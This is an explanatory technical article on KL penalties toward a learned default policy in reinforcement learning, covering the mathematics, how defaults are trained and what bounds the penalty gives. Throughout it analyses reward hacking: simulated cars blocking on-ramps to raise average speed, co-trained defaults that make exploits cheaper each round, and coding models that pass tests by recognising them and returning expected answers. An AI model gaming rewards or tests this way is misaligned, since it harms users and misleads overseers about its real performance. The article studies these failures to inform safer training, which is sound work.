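# KL penalties toward a learned default policy: when they keep a trained agent close to acceptable behaviour and when they fail

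## The default policy, the KL penalty and the claim made for them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A KL penalty toward a default policy lowers the score when the agent acts unlike a model of ordinary behaviour. This model is the default policy, and engineers train it on recordings of people, on text or on the behaviour of earlier agents. Researchers hope the agent will do better than the default policy while still behaving in ways people already accept. They have used the penalty on simulated robots, music and chatbots. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it the most popular form of restraint, as of 2026, for language models that learn from human feedback.

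A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The trusted policy is the one followed by the people or process whose behaviour counts as acceptable. Engineers almost never have a formula for it, so they learn the default policy, π0, from samples of that behaviour. The agent policy, π, is the one being trained. The default policy is also called the reference, base, prior, anchor or behavioural policy. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "default policy".

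*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows why a designer would want the restraint, using a simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic among many human drivers. The designers want short commutes, so the true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles. A designer might instead train the agent on a proxy reward, or stand-in, such as average speed. This is sensible under normal driving, because commutes are short when cars move fast. However, an agent that maximises average speed learns to park its cars across the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, but the cars behind the blockade do not move, and their commutes grow without limit.

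This is reward hacking, which Laidlaw and colleagues define relative to the default policy. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the default policy visits. Hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the default policy does. The first condition excludes reward functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. The second sets the threshold at the default policy's performance. If the trained cars leave commuters worse off than ordinary human driving would, the designers should have stayed with ordinary driving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the same definition.

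### Measuring departure in nats

The penalty needs a number for how far the agent has moved from the default. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) supplies it. In a situation s,

KL(π‖π0) = Σₐ π(a|s) · ln[ π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ].

The KL divergence of the agent from the default policy is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the default's, averaged over the actions the agent takes. It is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability.

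In an invented example, an autonomous car on an on-ramp can either merge or stop, and the default policy merges with probability 0.99 and stops with probability 0.01. If the agent stops half the time, its KL divergence from the default policy is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61 nats. The divergence is only 0.14 nats if the agent stops one time in ten, and ln 100, about 4.6 nats, if it always stops.

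The order of the two policies matters. With the agent first, the penalty is large for doing what the default rarely does and small for omitting what the default often does. Suppose the default uses the left lane half the time and the agent never uses it. The penalty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the order is swapped to KL(π0‖π), the penalty for the same omission is infinite, because the average is now over the default's actions and the agent gives one of them zero probability. Putting the agent first therefore suits someone who worries about new and strange behaviour. It is less suited to preserving habits, because the agent can drop a precaution that trusted people take only half the time and incur a penalty of just 0.69 nats per decision.

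In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call the KL penalty the "safety-conscious" way to enforce closeness, compared with measures that depend only on differences in probability. The KL penalty rises much more when a very unlikely action becomes plausible than when a common one becomes slightly more common. Raising an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.02 nats to the penalty. Raising another's from one in a million to roughly one in ten moves about the same amount of probability but adds 1.06 nats, about fifty times as much. If the default gives an action zero probability, the penalty for giving it any probability is infinite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this rarely happens with language models, since they give nearly every token (a word or piece of a word) some small chance, although the probability of a particular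 whole response can be extremely low.

The literature has no settled names for the two argument orders of the KL divergence, so reading the formula is safer than relying on the name. Lambert calls KL(π‖π0) the "reverse" KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the same expression the "forward" KL.

### The objective

The agent trains to maximise

J(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − β · E[ Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π0(·|sₜ) ) ],

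where r is the reward for action aₜ in situation sₜ at step t, and both expectations run over the trajectories that the agent itself produces. Galashov and colleagues write it this way, with a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. The penalty coefficient β is the reward that the agent forfeits per nat. At β = 0 the default drops out and only reward counts, which according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) opens the door to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before. As β grows very large, the agent becomes a copy of the default.

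*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) uses a coin toss to illustrate the tradeoff between reward and closeness to the default. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the default is a fair coin. A controller may bias the coin by any amount, but each nat of KL divergence from the fair coin adds 1 to the cost. Leaving the coin fair costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails every time costs 0.69, all of it from the KL penalty. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when heads comes up with probability 0.27. This optimum favours the rewarding outcome but keeps some of the default's randomness. In general, the optimum has a simple closed form.

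The expectations are taken over the agent's own trajectories, so the penalty measures how far the agent's policy differs from the default in the situations the agent reaches, including any that the default would never reach. The penalty also adds up across steps. A tenth of a nat per step is hardly noticeable at any one step but comes to ten nats over a hundred steps.

Some designers prefer a KL budget, a hard cap on total divergence over an episode, to a penalty per nat. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a scheme in between in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β by at most 2% per update until the divergence settled near a target. One target was 8 nats for a continuation of 24 tokens. At that divergence, a typical continuation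 sampled from the agent is about 3,000 times as probable under the agent as under the default, so even a policy that people would describe as "close" can assign very different probabilities from the default.

### Where the penalty came from

The mathematics is older than the safety argument, and its first users had other aims. Todorov wanted optimal control problems that a computer could solve efficiently. He let a controller change the probabilities of what happens next and penalised it by the KL divergence from the system's "passive dynamics", its behaviour when left alone. This made the central equation of the problem linear. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, named such tasks KL control problems and showed that solving them amounts to statistical inference. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making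 with information processing costs*, reached nearly the same formula from bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited time and computing power. An antelope fleeing a predator, for example, has no time to weigh every escape route. Ortega and Braun's decision-maker therefore maximises expected utility minus a KL term, which represents the resources needed to change its prior behaviour into its final behaviour.

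In Todorov's discrete problems, the default is usually a random walk, so the KL term measures effort rather than good conduct. The penalty took on its present meaning when the default became a model of something people valued. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to predict the next note in real melodies and froze a copy as the default. They then trained a second network with a reward based on rules of music theory and a penalty for diverging from the default, treating each note as an action. Part of their reason was that designers often cannot fully trust a reward they have written by hand, which is the core of the safety argument. In *Distral*, Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) learned the default from agents working on several tasks, and Galashov and colleagues hid part of the situation from the default so that it would learn general habits.

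Ziegler and colleagues then applied the penalty to language models trained on human judgement. Labellers chose the best of four continuations of a text, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The researchers trained the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for diverging from its starting point. The default is still usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning.

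### The argument for safety, link by link

Researchers give two reasons for keeping an agent near the default policy. The first is that if the default behaves acceptably, an agent close to it should too. Cohen and colleagues, who go on to argue against this claim, put it as follows: very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the default remain very unlikely under the agent. The second is that the reward may be a reliable measure only near the default. Ziegler and colleagues say that one purpose of their penalty is to stop the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. The on-ramp blockade illustrates both reasons. Human drivers hardly ever stop on the ramp indefinitely, and average speed is a good guide to commute time only when cars don't stop there that way.

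Put together, the case for the penalty needs five things to be true.

1. The trusted policy is acceptable. Cohen and colleagues ask for fairly little here: the trusted people need only avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, and may be untrustworthy in other ways. Drivers who speed can still serve if the concern is blocked ramps. But if the people in the recordings do the harmful thing themselves, the penalty pulls the agent toward the harm.

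2. The default policy copies the trusted policy well. Imitation training pushes the model to give high probability to what people did, which makes KL(trusted‖default) small. The opposite order can stay large. Suppose that people never stop on the ramp and the model gives stopping a 1% chance. By the measure that training uses, this is an error of 0.01 nats. Yet the agent pays its penalty against the model and not against the people, so for 4.6 nats it can always do something that no trusted driver would ever do.

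3. The penalty keeps the agent near the default. So long as the total bill is small, actions that the default almost never takes should stay rare. The bill is an average, though, and over a long episode an agent could imitate the default at almost every step and spend its whole allowance on one decision. Ordinary engineering can also break this link. *Probe with Participation Trophies* warns that differentiating the log-ratio on tokens already sampled, an easy shortcut in code, does not in general give the gradient of the KL divergence.

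4. Nearness in action probabilities means nearness in outcomes. The penalty compares choices, whereas people care about where the choices lead. A car that steers very slightly further left than the default at each moment stays close to it in every decision and may still end up in the wrong lane. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore distinguish a policy's action probabilities from its occupancy measure, the distribution of states, or of states and actions, that it visits over time. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, and treats the whole reply as one action, the two comparisons coincide. Over longer tasks they can come apart.

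5. The reward never pays enough to outbid the penalty. With β at 1, a car that always stops on the ramp forfeits 4.6 units of reward at that decision. If the blockade adds 5 units of proxy reward, blocking is worth it. A designer can raise β to 10 and the price to 46, but then every useful departure costs ten times as much as well. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes the same bind in language models, where training without any constraint often ends in incoherent text and training with the KL term limits how far the model can improve. To choose β well, the designer would need some idea of how large the errors in the proxy can get, and those errors are usually what nobody knows.

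Any one of these can fail while the other four hold, and fixing one seldom helps the rest. Even a flawless copy of careful drivers gives no protection if exploiting a fault in the reward gains the agent enough to outweigh the penalty on a thousand nats of divergence. Raising β doesn't help if the copy already gives the harmful act substantial probability. A KL budget caps divergence however large the reward, but the designer still has to trust the copy, and the car can still drift out of its lane within the cap.

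## How a default policy is learned and what it contains

A KL penalty pulls the agent toward whatever behaviour the default policy contains, good or bad, so the penalty's value as a restraint depends on how the default was trained. Engineers can train the default on recordings of people, then freeze it before reinforcement learning starts. They can also keep training it during reinforcement learning, on the behaviour of the agents it regularises. Much of the research in robotics and games trained the default alongside the agents, mainly to make them learn faster. The experiments measured reward and learning speed, not whether the agents behaved acceptably.

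### Distral: a default distilled from several agents

In Distral, Teh and colleagues train one agent per task, plus a single default that all the agents share. The default comes from distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the action probabilities of others. Each of the n tasks has its own reward function rᵢ and its own policy πᵢ, and the algorithm maximises

J(π0, π₁, …, πₙ) = Σᵢ Eᵢ[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) − β ln[ πᵢ(aₜ|sₜ) / π0(aₜ|sₜ) ] − c ln πᵢ(aₜ|sₜ) ) ].

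Here Eᵢ is the average over the trajectories of agent i, γ is the discount factor, and the term with β is the KL penalty. The term with c is an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for varying its choices so that it keeps exploring.

The simplest version alternates between two updates. First, the default stays fixed while each agent learns its own task under the penalty. Each agent's policy becomes a reweighted copy of the default, with more probability on actions of high long-run value and less on the rest. Then the agents stay fixed while the default changes. The only part of the objective that still depends on the default π0 is the average of ln π0(a|s) over the actions the agents took. Maximising that average is ordinary imitation learning, with the agents as demonstrators. In each state, the best default gives each action its average probability across the agents, weighted by how often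 each agent visits that state. The new default regularises the agents in the next round. With large neural networks this alternation can be slow, so Teh and colleagues update the agents and the default together.

The first test of Distral used a small grid world, where a corridor joins two rooms and each task puts the goal in a different place. The default learned to keep moving in the same direction along the corridor, which helps with any goal in the far room, and the agents learned faster than agents trained separately. The harder tests used three-dimensional first-person environments, with 36 training runs per algorithm. On eight mazes, the Distral variants learned faster and finished with higher scores than all three versions of A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also did better on four navigation tasks. On eight levels of laser tag, which differed more from one another,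 Distral was not significantly better than separate A3C agents. A shared default seems to help more when the tasks call for more of the same behaviour.

Only the task rewards in the objective refer to acceptable behaviour. Teh and colleagues show that with a single task and no entropy bonus, the best default policy is an exact copy of the agent. The KL divergence is then zero, and the agent maximises reward as if there were no penalty. The entropy bonus keeps the agent from becoming fully deterministic, but it rewards randomness whether the behaviour is good or bad.

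### Hiding information from the default

Galashov and colleagues prevent the default from becoming a copy of the agent's policy by withholding some of the agent's information from it. For example, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot might receive the robot's joint positions and the target's location, while the default receives only the joint positions. The default can then learn how the robot walks without being able to predict where it is heading.

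The best default in this arrangement is the agent's average behaviour over the hidden information. To see why, hold the visible information fixed and let π̄ be that average. The log-ratio ln(π/π0) is the sum of ln(π/π̄) and ln(π̄/π0). Averaging over the hidden information and the agent's actions gives

E[ KL(π‖π0) ] = E[ KL(π‖π̄) ] + KL(π̄‖π0).

The default appears only in the last term, which is never negative and equals zero when π0 = π̄. Suppose a robot at a fork always turns toward its goal, which is on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A default that does not receive the goal as input should give each turn a probability of one half, which makes the KL penalty ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at every fork. If the default instead turned left with probability 0.9, the penalty would average 1.20 nats. The extra 0.51 nats is the KL divergence of the even split from the lopsided one.

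The remaining term, E[KL(π‖π̄)], is the mutual information between the hidden information and the action, given what the default receives. It measures how much an observer could learn about the hidden goal by watching the robot act. Since the last term is never negative,

I(hidden information; action | visible information) ≤ E[ KL(π‖π0) ].

The method therefore penalises an upper bound on the hidden information's influence. This connects it to the information bottleneck, which limits how much information may pass from an input to an output. The robot may use its knowledge of the goal, but doing so incurs a penalty, so it does best to behave the same way wherever the goal makes little difference.

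Galashov and colleagues tested this on three simulated bodies: a jumping ball with 3 degrees of freedom, a quadruped with 12 and a humanoid with 28. The default sped up learning considerably when the body was complex and the reward was sparse, such as a reward given only when the agent reached a target. It had little or no effect when the body was simple or the reward gave constant feedback. On one quadruped task, a default that received only information about the body also worked better than a penalty toward an older copy of the agent, refreshed every 100 steps. On that task, the KL divergence stayed low while the quadruped walked between targets and spiked near each target, where it had to depart from its habitual movement to stop and turn.

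An even simpler default helped in DMLab-30, a set of thirty first-person tasks. The agent chose among 648 combinations of movements, and the default received no information, so it gave the same probabilities at every step. It outperformed a uniform default, which treats all 648 actions alike, because it had learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%. The advantage disappeared when the researchers returned to a smaller, hand-picked set of actions that already favoured forward movement. The default had learned the same preference that people had built into that set, but only because moving forward earned reward. Galashov and colleagues note that the objective does not favour any particular behaviour in advance.

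### Keeping the default simple

Hiding information requires the designer to know what to hide. Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, give the default the same inputs as the agent and penalise its complexity instead. The minimum description length principle recommends the model that gives the shortest total description of some data, counting both the model and whatever the model fails to predict. In this case the data are the actions of agents that have learned their tasks. The default has a probability distribution ν over its network weights, and training minimises

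E[ KL(πᵢ‖π_w) ] + KL(ν‖p),

where π_w is the default with weights w drawn from ν, and p is a prior that favours weights near zero. The first term measures how badly the default predicts the agents. The second measures how much detail the default needs in order to predict them. Inputs that help little on average drop out.

In one experiment, the agent had to reach goals in a grid of four rooms. The goals appeared in two of the rooms for the first 20,000 episodes and in the other two for the next 20,000. The simple default received the goal as input but learned to ignore it. Moskovitz and colleagues measured cumulative regret, the total reward lost in the second phase compared with an optimal agent. Regret was about 108,000 with the simple default, 123,000 with a default that could not receive the goal, and 125,000 with no learned default, but these differences are within the statistical error.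 Regret was clearly higher, at 177,000, with a learned default that had no constraint, because it had copied the agent and so carried over the goals of the first phase.

A cart-pole experiment gave a starker example of a default policy passing on a bad habit. An agent whose unconstrained default was learned by balancing the pole never learned to swing it up from below. The same kind of default helped a great deal when the previous task had also involved swinging the pole up.

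In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) use the method to model human habit. They trained an agent to walk to whichever of two goals it was told to, with one goal coming up more often. They then disabled the agent's own network so that only the default policy chose actions. The agent ignored the instruction and walked to the more frequent goal. The default had stored what the agent usually did, and it preferred that goal only because the agent had gone there more often.

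### What enters a co-trained default

In *Towards an Understanding of Default Policies in Multitask Policy Optimization*, Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues (2021) prove that a learned default gives a better guarantee on learning speed than a uniform one if the learned default is closer, on average, to the optimal policy. The theorem uses the swapped order KL(π0‖π). When each situation has one best action, the condition means giving that action more than its even share of probability, which is 1/648 in the DMLab case. They also advise updating the default late in each task, when the agent is already close to optimal, because early agents are inconsistent.

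This is sensible advice for faster learning, but "optimal" is measured by the reward the agent receives. If that reward is a flawed proxy, a default that quickly leads new agents to exploit the flaw counts as excellent. Waiting until the agents are close to optimal means copying them after they have had the most time to find the flaw.

Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact description of the best shared default, which behaves as though someone had picked a task at random and then run the agent trained for it. At each step it mixes the task policies, weighting each by the probability that its task would have produced the history so far. As a result, the default's support, the set of actions with nonzero probability, grows during training until it covers the behaviour of every task policy (Le and Ta, 2023, *Distill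 Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization*).

The mixture also limits the size of the penalty. Suppose n equally likely tasks share the same physics, and the default takes the whole history into account. The best default then gives any trajectory at least 1/n of the probability that a given task policy gives it, so the agent's total KL divergence from the default over an episode can never exceed ln n. With eight tasks the limit is 2.1 nats, however long the episode lasts. By comparison, under a fixed default that stops on the ramp 1% of the time, an agent that is certain to stop there once incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats. The co-trained default does deter an agent from a trick that no other task uses, but the penalty cannot exceed ln n, and it hardly deters a trick that all the tasks use.

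Suppose autonomous cars are trained on two tasks with the same flawed reward, average highway speed. They leave by the east exit in one task and the west exit in the other. Both tasks begin at the same on-ramp, where a car can either merge or stop to block the traffic behind, and stopping earns 3 units more proxy reward. The default starts at the human rate of stopping, 1%. If β is 1 and the entropy bonus is ignored, the best response to the penalty multiplies the default's odds of stopping by e³, or about 20. After each round, the default becomes the average of the two agents, which behave identically on the ramp.

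| Round | Default's probability of stopping | KL penalty for always stopping (nats) | Agents' probability of stopping after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.78 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.01 | 0.999 |

With a frozen default, the cars would have stayed at the first row, stopping 17% of the time. That is bad, but further training would not make it worse. With the co-trained default, each round of misbehaviour reduces the penalty for misbehaving in the next. By the fourth round, a car that blocks the ramp every time incurs a penalty of only 0.01 nats. The penalty now falls mainly on the legitimate difference between the tasks. The default has averaged east and west into an even split, so a car that always takes its correct exit incurs 0.69 nats.

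If we added an entropy bonus with c = 1 to this example, the cars would converge to stopping about 95% of the time. This would happen from any starting default that gives both actions some probability, so starting the default from human driving has no lasting effect. Hiding the destination from the default would not help, because the cars stop whatever their destination. A penalty on complexity would not help either, because "always stop" is about as simple as a rule can be.

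Designers can slow this process by updating the default less often. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019) regularises the agent toward a separate copy of the default that changes only at intervals. Between updates, the KL penalty for a new behaviour stays the same. At the next update, the copy incorporates whatever the agent did despite the penalty. Periodic resets of the reference policy in language-model training raise the same issue.

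### Defaults fixed before training

A default policy trained on human behaviour and then frozen can preserve a standard of behaviour that did not come from the reward. The usual method is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded pairs of situations and actions. *REGEN* (2026) describes this as maximum-likelihood estimation on expert trajectories and notes its best-known weakness, that a cloned policy's small errors build up as it moves away from the recorded situations. The calculation matches the distillation step in Distral, but here the demonstrators are people the designers chose, and the reward does not affect their recorded actions.

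The choice of recordings therefore determines what counts as acceptable behaviour, and the default policy reproduces faults about as often as they occur in the recordings. If 5% of drivers in the data block a junction, an accurate clone blocks it 5% of the time. Removing those drivers from the data increases the agent's KL penalty for blocking. Recording more drivers of the same kind only makes the estimate of the 5% more precise.

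Cloning can also lose the reason for a precaution. Suppose drivers brake at a crossing whenever a pedestrian is waiting, which happens one time in ten. If the recordings come from a camera that does not show the pavement, the default brakes 10% of the time whether or not anyone is waiting. An agent that never brakes then incurs a penalty of 0.11 nats per crossing, while an agent with better sensors that brakes exactly when it should incurs 0.33 nats on average. This happens even though every recorded driver behaved perfectly and the default is the best possible clone given its inputs. Galashov and colleagues deliberately average over hidden information in the same way, but here the averaging gives the agent that never brakes the lower penalty.

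For language models, the default policy starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large collection of text. That text contains fraud, abuse and confident mistakes alongside useful writing, and a good predictor has to give all of these some probability in the contexts where they occur. The pretrained model therefore reflects what people write, including much that people would not find acceptable. Instruction tuning narrows this default by training the model further on examples of good answers to requests, as judged by whoever wrote or selected them.

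Such tuning makes bad responses rarer without necessarily removing them. If it cuts the probability of an abusive reply from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, the KL divergence for always giving that reply rises from 6.9 to 11.5 nats. Every further tenfold reduction adds 2.3 nats. But a reply that tuning has made very rare in ordinary conversation may remain fairly likely after an unusual request that the examples did not cover.

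A frozen default is useful in practice because engineers can examine it before training the agent. They can sample from it, count how often it takes actions they already know are harmful, and change the data it learns from if the count is too high. The result stays valid for the situations they tested throughout the agent's training, because the default does not change. With a co-trained default, they would have to repeat the test after every update, and a bad result might mean only that the agents had already learned the harmful behaviour.

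However, a frozen model's standards did not necessarily come from people. Developers now often train specialist language models by reinforcement learning and distil them into one general model. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) includes a version in which single-task specialists generate responses and a student model learns to imitate them all. This is the distillation half of Distral, applied to language models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student that learns from two experts, one trained for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The student writes its own responses, and the expert for that kind of task supplies the target probabilities for each token.

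A developer could freeze a student of this kind and use it as the default for another round of reinforcement learning. The default would then contain habits learned from earlier rewards as well as from human text. Suppose a coding specialist had learned to pass tests by recognising them and returning the expected answers, and the student had picked up the trick. The new agent's KL penalty for using the trick would be small from the first step of training, even though the default never changed.

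## What the penalty guarantees about the agent's behaviour

Even a default policy trained on the behaviour of careful people usually gives harmful actions some probability, and a flawed reward may favour those actions. If the agent optimises perfectly, engineers can calculate exactly how far training can raise the probability of those actions. They can calculate a weaker limit for any agent whose KL divergence from the default policy they can measure.

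### The best policy for a single decision

Suppose the agent makes one choice, action a earns reward r(a), and the designer charges β per nat. Multiply each default probability by exp(r(a)/β), then rescale so that the results sum to one:

π*(a) = π0(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σₐ π0(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

Solving this for r(a) and substituting into the objective gives

E[r(a)] − β · KL(π‖π0) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

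The term β ln Z does not depend on the agent. The KL divergence from π* is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity for language models. In Todorov's coin problem, where heads has a reward of −1 and β is 1, the formula gives heads a probability of 0.5e⁻¹/(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5), which is the 0.27 quoted earlier.

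An action with zero probability under the default policy keeps zero probability under the optimal penalised policy, which multiplies each default probability by a factor that depends on reward. No finite reward can make that product nonzero. This guarantee is absolute, but it seldom applies to language models.

For all other actions, the odds depend on the reward gap:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β ).

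This is how a bonus of 3 raised the odds of blocking the on-ramp about twentyfold in the earlier example. If the default takes an action one time in a million, the trained agent will take it half the time once its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by 13.8β. For an action a thousand times rarer, the required gap rises only to 20.7β.

The penalty also limits how much any single action's probability can rise. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, no action can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the default, because Z is at least exp(r/β), where r is the lowest reward. The limit loosens quickly as β shrinks. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems at values of β from 0.05 to 1, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With these rewards, a solution can become at most 2.7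 times as likely at β = 1, and at most 485 million times as likely at β = 0.05.

In a task with many steps, the optimal policy has the same form at each decision, but with long-run value in place of immediate reward. Long-run value is the reward for the action plus the best penalised score the agent can expect afterwards, so its range can grow with the length of the task. For example, a thousand steps with rewards between 0 and 0.01 give a range of up to 10. At β = 1, this allows the optimal policy to make an action up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the default policy at a single decision.

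The guarantee is stronger for pass/fail rewards. As β shrinks, π* approaches the default policy filtered to answers that pass. If the default passes with probability v, no answer becomes more than 1/v times as likely, however small β is. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* treats this filtered default as the natural target, but shows that training cannot aim at it directly using KL divergence in the usual order, because that divergence is infinite for any policy that ever fails, and a standard language model always has some chance of failing.

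Filtering does not change the relative odds of passing answers. Suppose a coding model's default policy solves a task honestly in one attempt in 20 and passes by cheating in one attempt in 2,000. After training, about 1% of its passing answers are cheats, the same share as before. Now suppose that on a harder task the default solves the problem honestly in one attempt in 10,000 and passes by cheating in one in 1,000. The trained model passes nearly every time, and 91% of its passes are cheats.

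### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes's rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. Here the default is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this correspondence explains the penalty's purpose. The agent policy approximates the posterior, or updated distribution, and training searches for the policy closest to it, a method called variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole trajectories.

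Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be bad even with a perfect reward, because nobody wants a language model that can write only one text. They also use the Bayesian reading to distinguish failures in which the designer specifies the wrong target from failures in which training doesn't reach the right one.

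If the reward is flawed, training has the wrong target, and better training brings the agent closer to it. The coefficient β sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that a weak penalty amounts to taking the reward almost as absolute truth, while a strong one makes the update modest. In the on-ramp example, a mistake in the reward gives stopping a bonus of 3. At β = 1, that bonus counts as evidence favouring stopping by a factor of about 20.

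As Korbak and colleagues admit, the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing β. They also say that it does not yet explain why expected reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The closed form does produce this pattern in the simple case where the rewards of the default's outputs are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is σ, the optimal policy's expected reward exceeds the default's by exactly σ√(2·KL). This doesn't explain why imperfect training should follow the same pattern.

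### How likely a rare event can become

Real training seldom reaches π*, so a more useful guarantee would cover any agent, whatever its training. Let E be an event that matters, such as a blocked ramp. The default brings it about with probability p and the agent with probability q. Then

KL(π‖π0) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

The proof splits the divergence into three terms. The first measures the change in how often E happens and equals the right-hand side of the inequality. The second measures how differently the agent acts when E happens, weighted by q, and the third measures the same when E does not happen, weighted by 1 − q. The second and third terms cannot be negative, so dropping them gives the inequality. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) writes out the decomposition in the opposite order, with the training data first and the model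 second, but the algebra holds for any two distributions.

Solving for q gives the highest probability that an agent can give the event at a known divergence.

| KL divergence from the default | Default probability one in a thousand | One in a million | One in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 nats | no limit | 76% | 39% |

These limits are much looser than "close to the default" suggests. With a divergence of one nat, an event that happens one time in a million under the default can happen almost one time in ten under the agent. If the event were a million times rarer under the default, the limit would fall only by about half, because it depends on the logarithm of the event's probability. The agent's probability of the event, q, is never more than (KL + 0.69)/ln(1/p), where p is the probability under the default, though this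 simple formula overestimates the limit. Once the divergence reaches ln(1/p), which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event, the agent can make the event certain.

The bound is also tight. An agent reaches it by changing only how often E happens, and π* does this when the reward gives a bonus for E and is otherwise constant. At β = 1, a bonus of 11.6 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 9.5%, with a divergence of 1 nat.

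Pinsker's inequality is easier to use for common events. It limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, an event's probability cannot rise from 50% under the default policy to more than about 57%. But at 1 nat the inequality permits a change of 71 percentage points, so it is of little use for ruling out rare accidents. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) limits how far a worst-case environment can depart from the expected one by using Pinsker's inequality together with a bound that is useful when the divergence is small relative to the outcome's original probability.

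### Divergence adds up over an episode

The same bound covers whole episodes if the divergence does too. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Since the agent and the default face the same environment, the responses cancel when one probability is divided by the other. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, which gives the chain rule:

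KL over whole trajectories = E[ Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π0(·|sₜ) ) ],

where the average runs over the agent's own trajectories. The event E can now be anything that happens during the episode, including a collision at the end of a long drive. Its default probability p is the chance of that collision when the default policy drives the whole way.

A divergence of 0.01 nats is about enough to move a fair coin from 50% to 57% heads. At 0.01 nats per step, the total over 1,000 steps is 10 nats, which is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to 76%. To guarantee that the outcome stays below 1.2%, the average would have to be no more than 0.0001 nats per step. A guarantee about outcomes therefore depends on the total divergence, which is seldom small for long tasks.

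In a language model each token is a step, and training code estimates the sum from sampled text. Shah and colleagues tested the coding shortcut mentioned earlier, which includes the sampled log-ratio in the loss (the quantity that training reduces) and differentiates it. The penalty's gradient is then exactly zero on average, so the penalty exerts no consistent pull toward the default, whatever β is. In their experiments the shortcut made training unstable at several settings. Training was stable with a different estimator in the loss, the one the popular GRPO algorithm uses, but that estimator's gradient was not the gradient of the intended penalty.

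Of the four arrangements compared, only subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gave the right gradient on average, and only when the model trained on text generated by its current version. The formula for π* may therefore be a poor description of a model trained with one of the other arrangements. The event bound still applies if engineers measure the finished model's divergence instead of inferring it from β.

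### A price per nat and a cap on nats

Capping the KL divergence leads to the same family of policies as penalizing it. The best policy under a cap also multiplies the default's probabilities by an exponential of the reward, but the effective β is whatever value makes the divergence equal the cap. When more reward is available, a policy trained with a fixed β diverges further from the default, whereas a cap keeps the divergence the same and the effective β rises.

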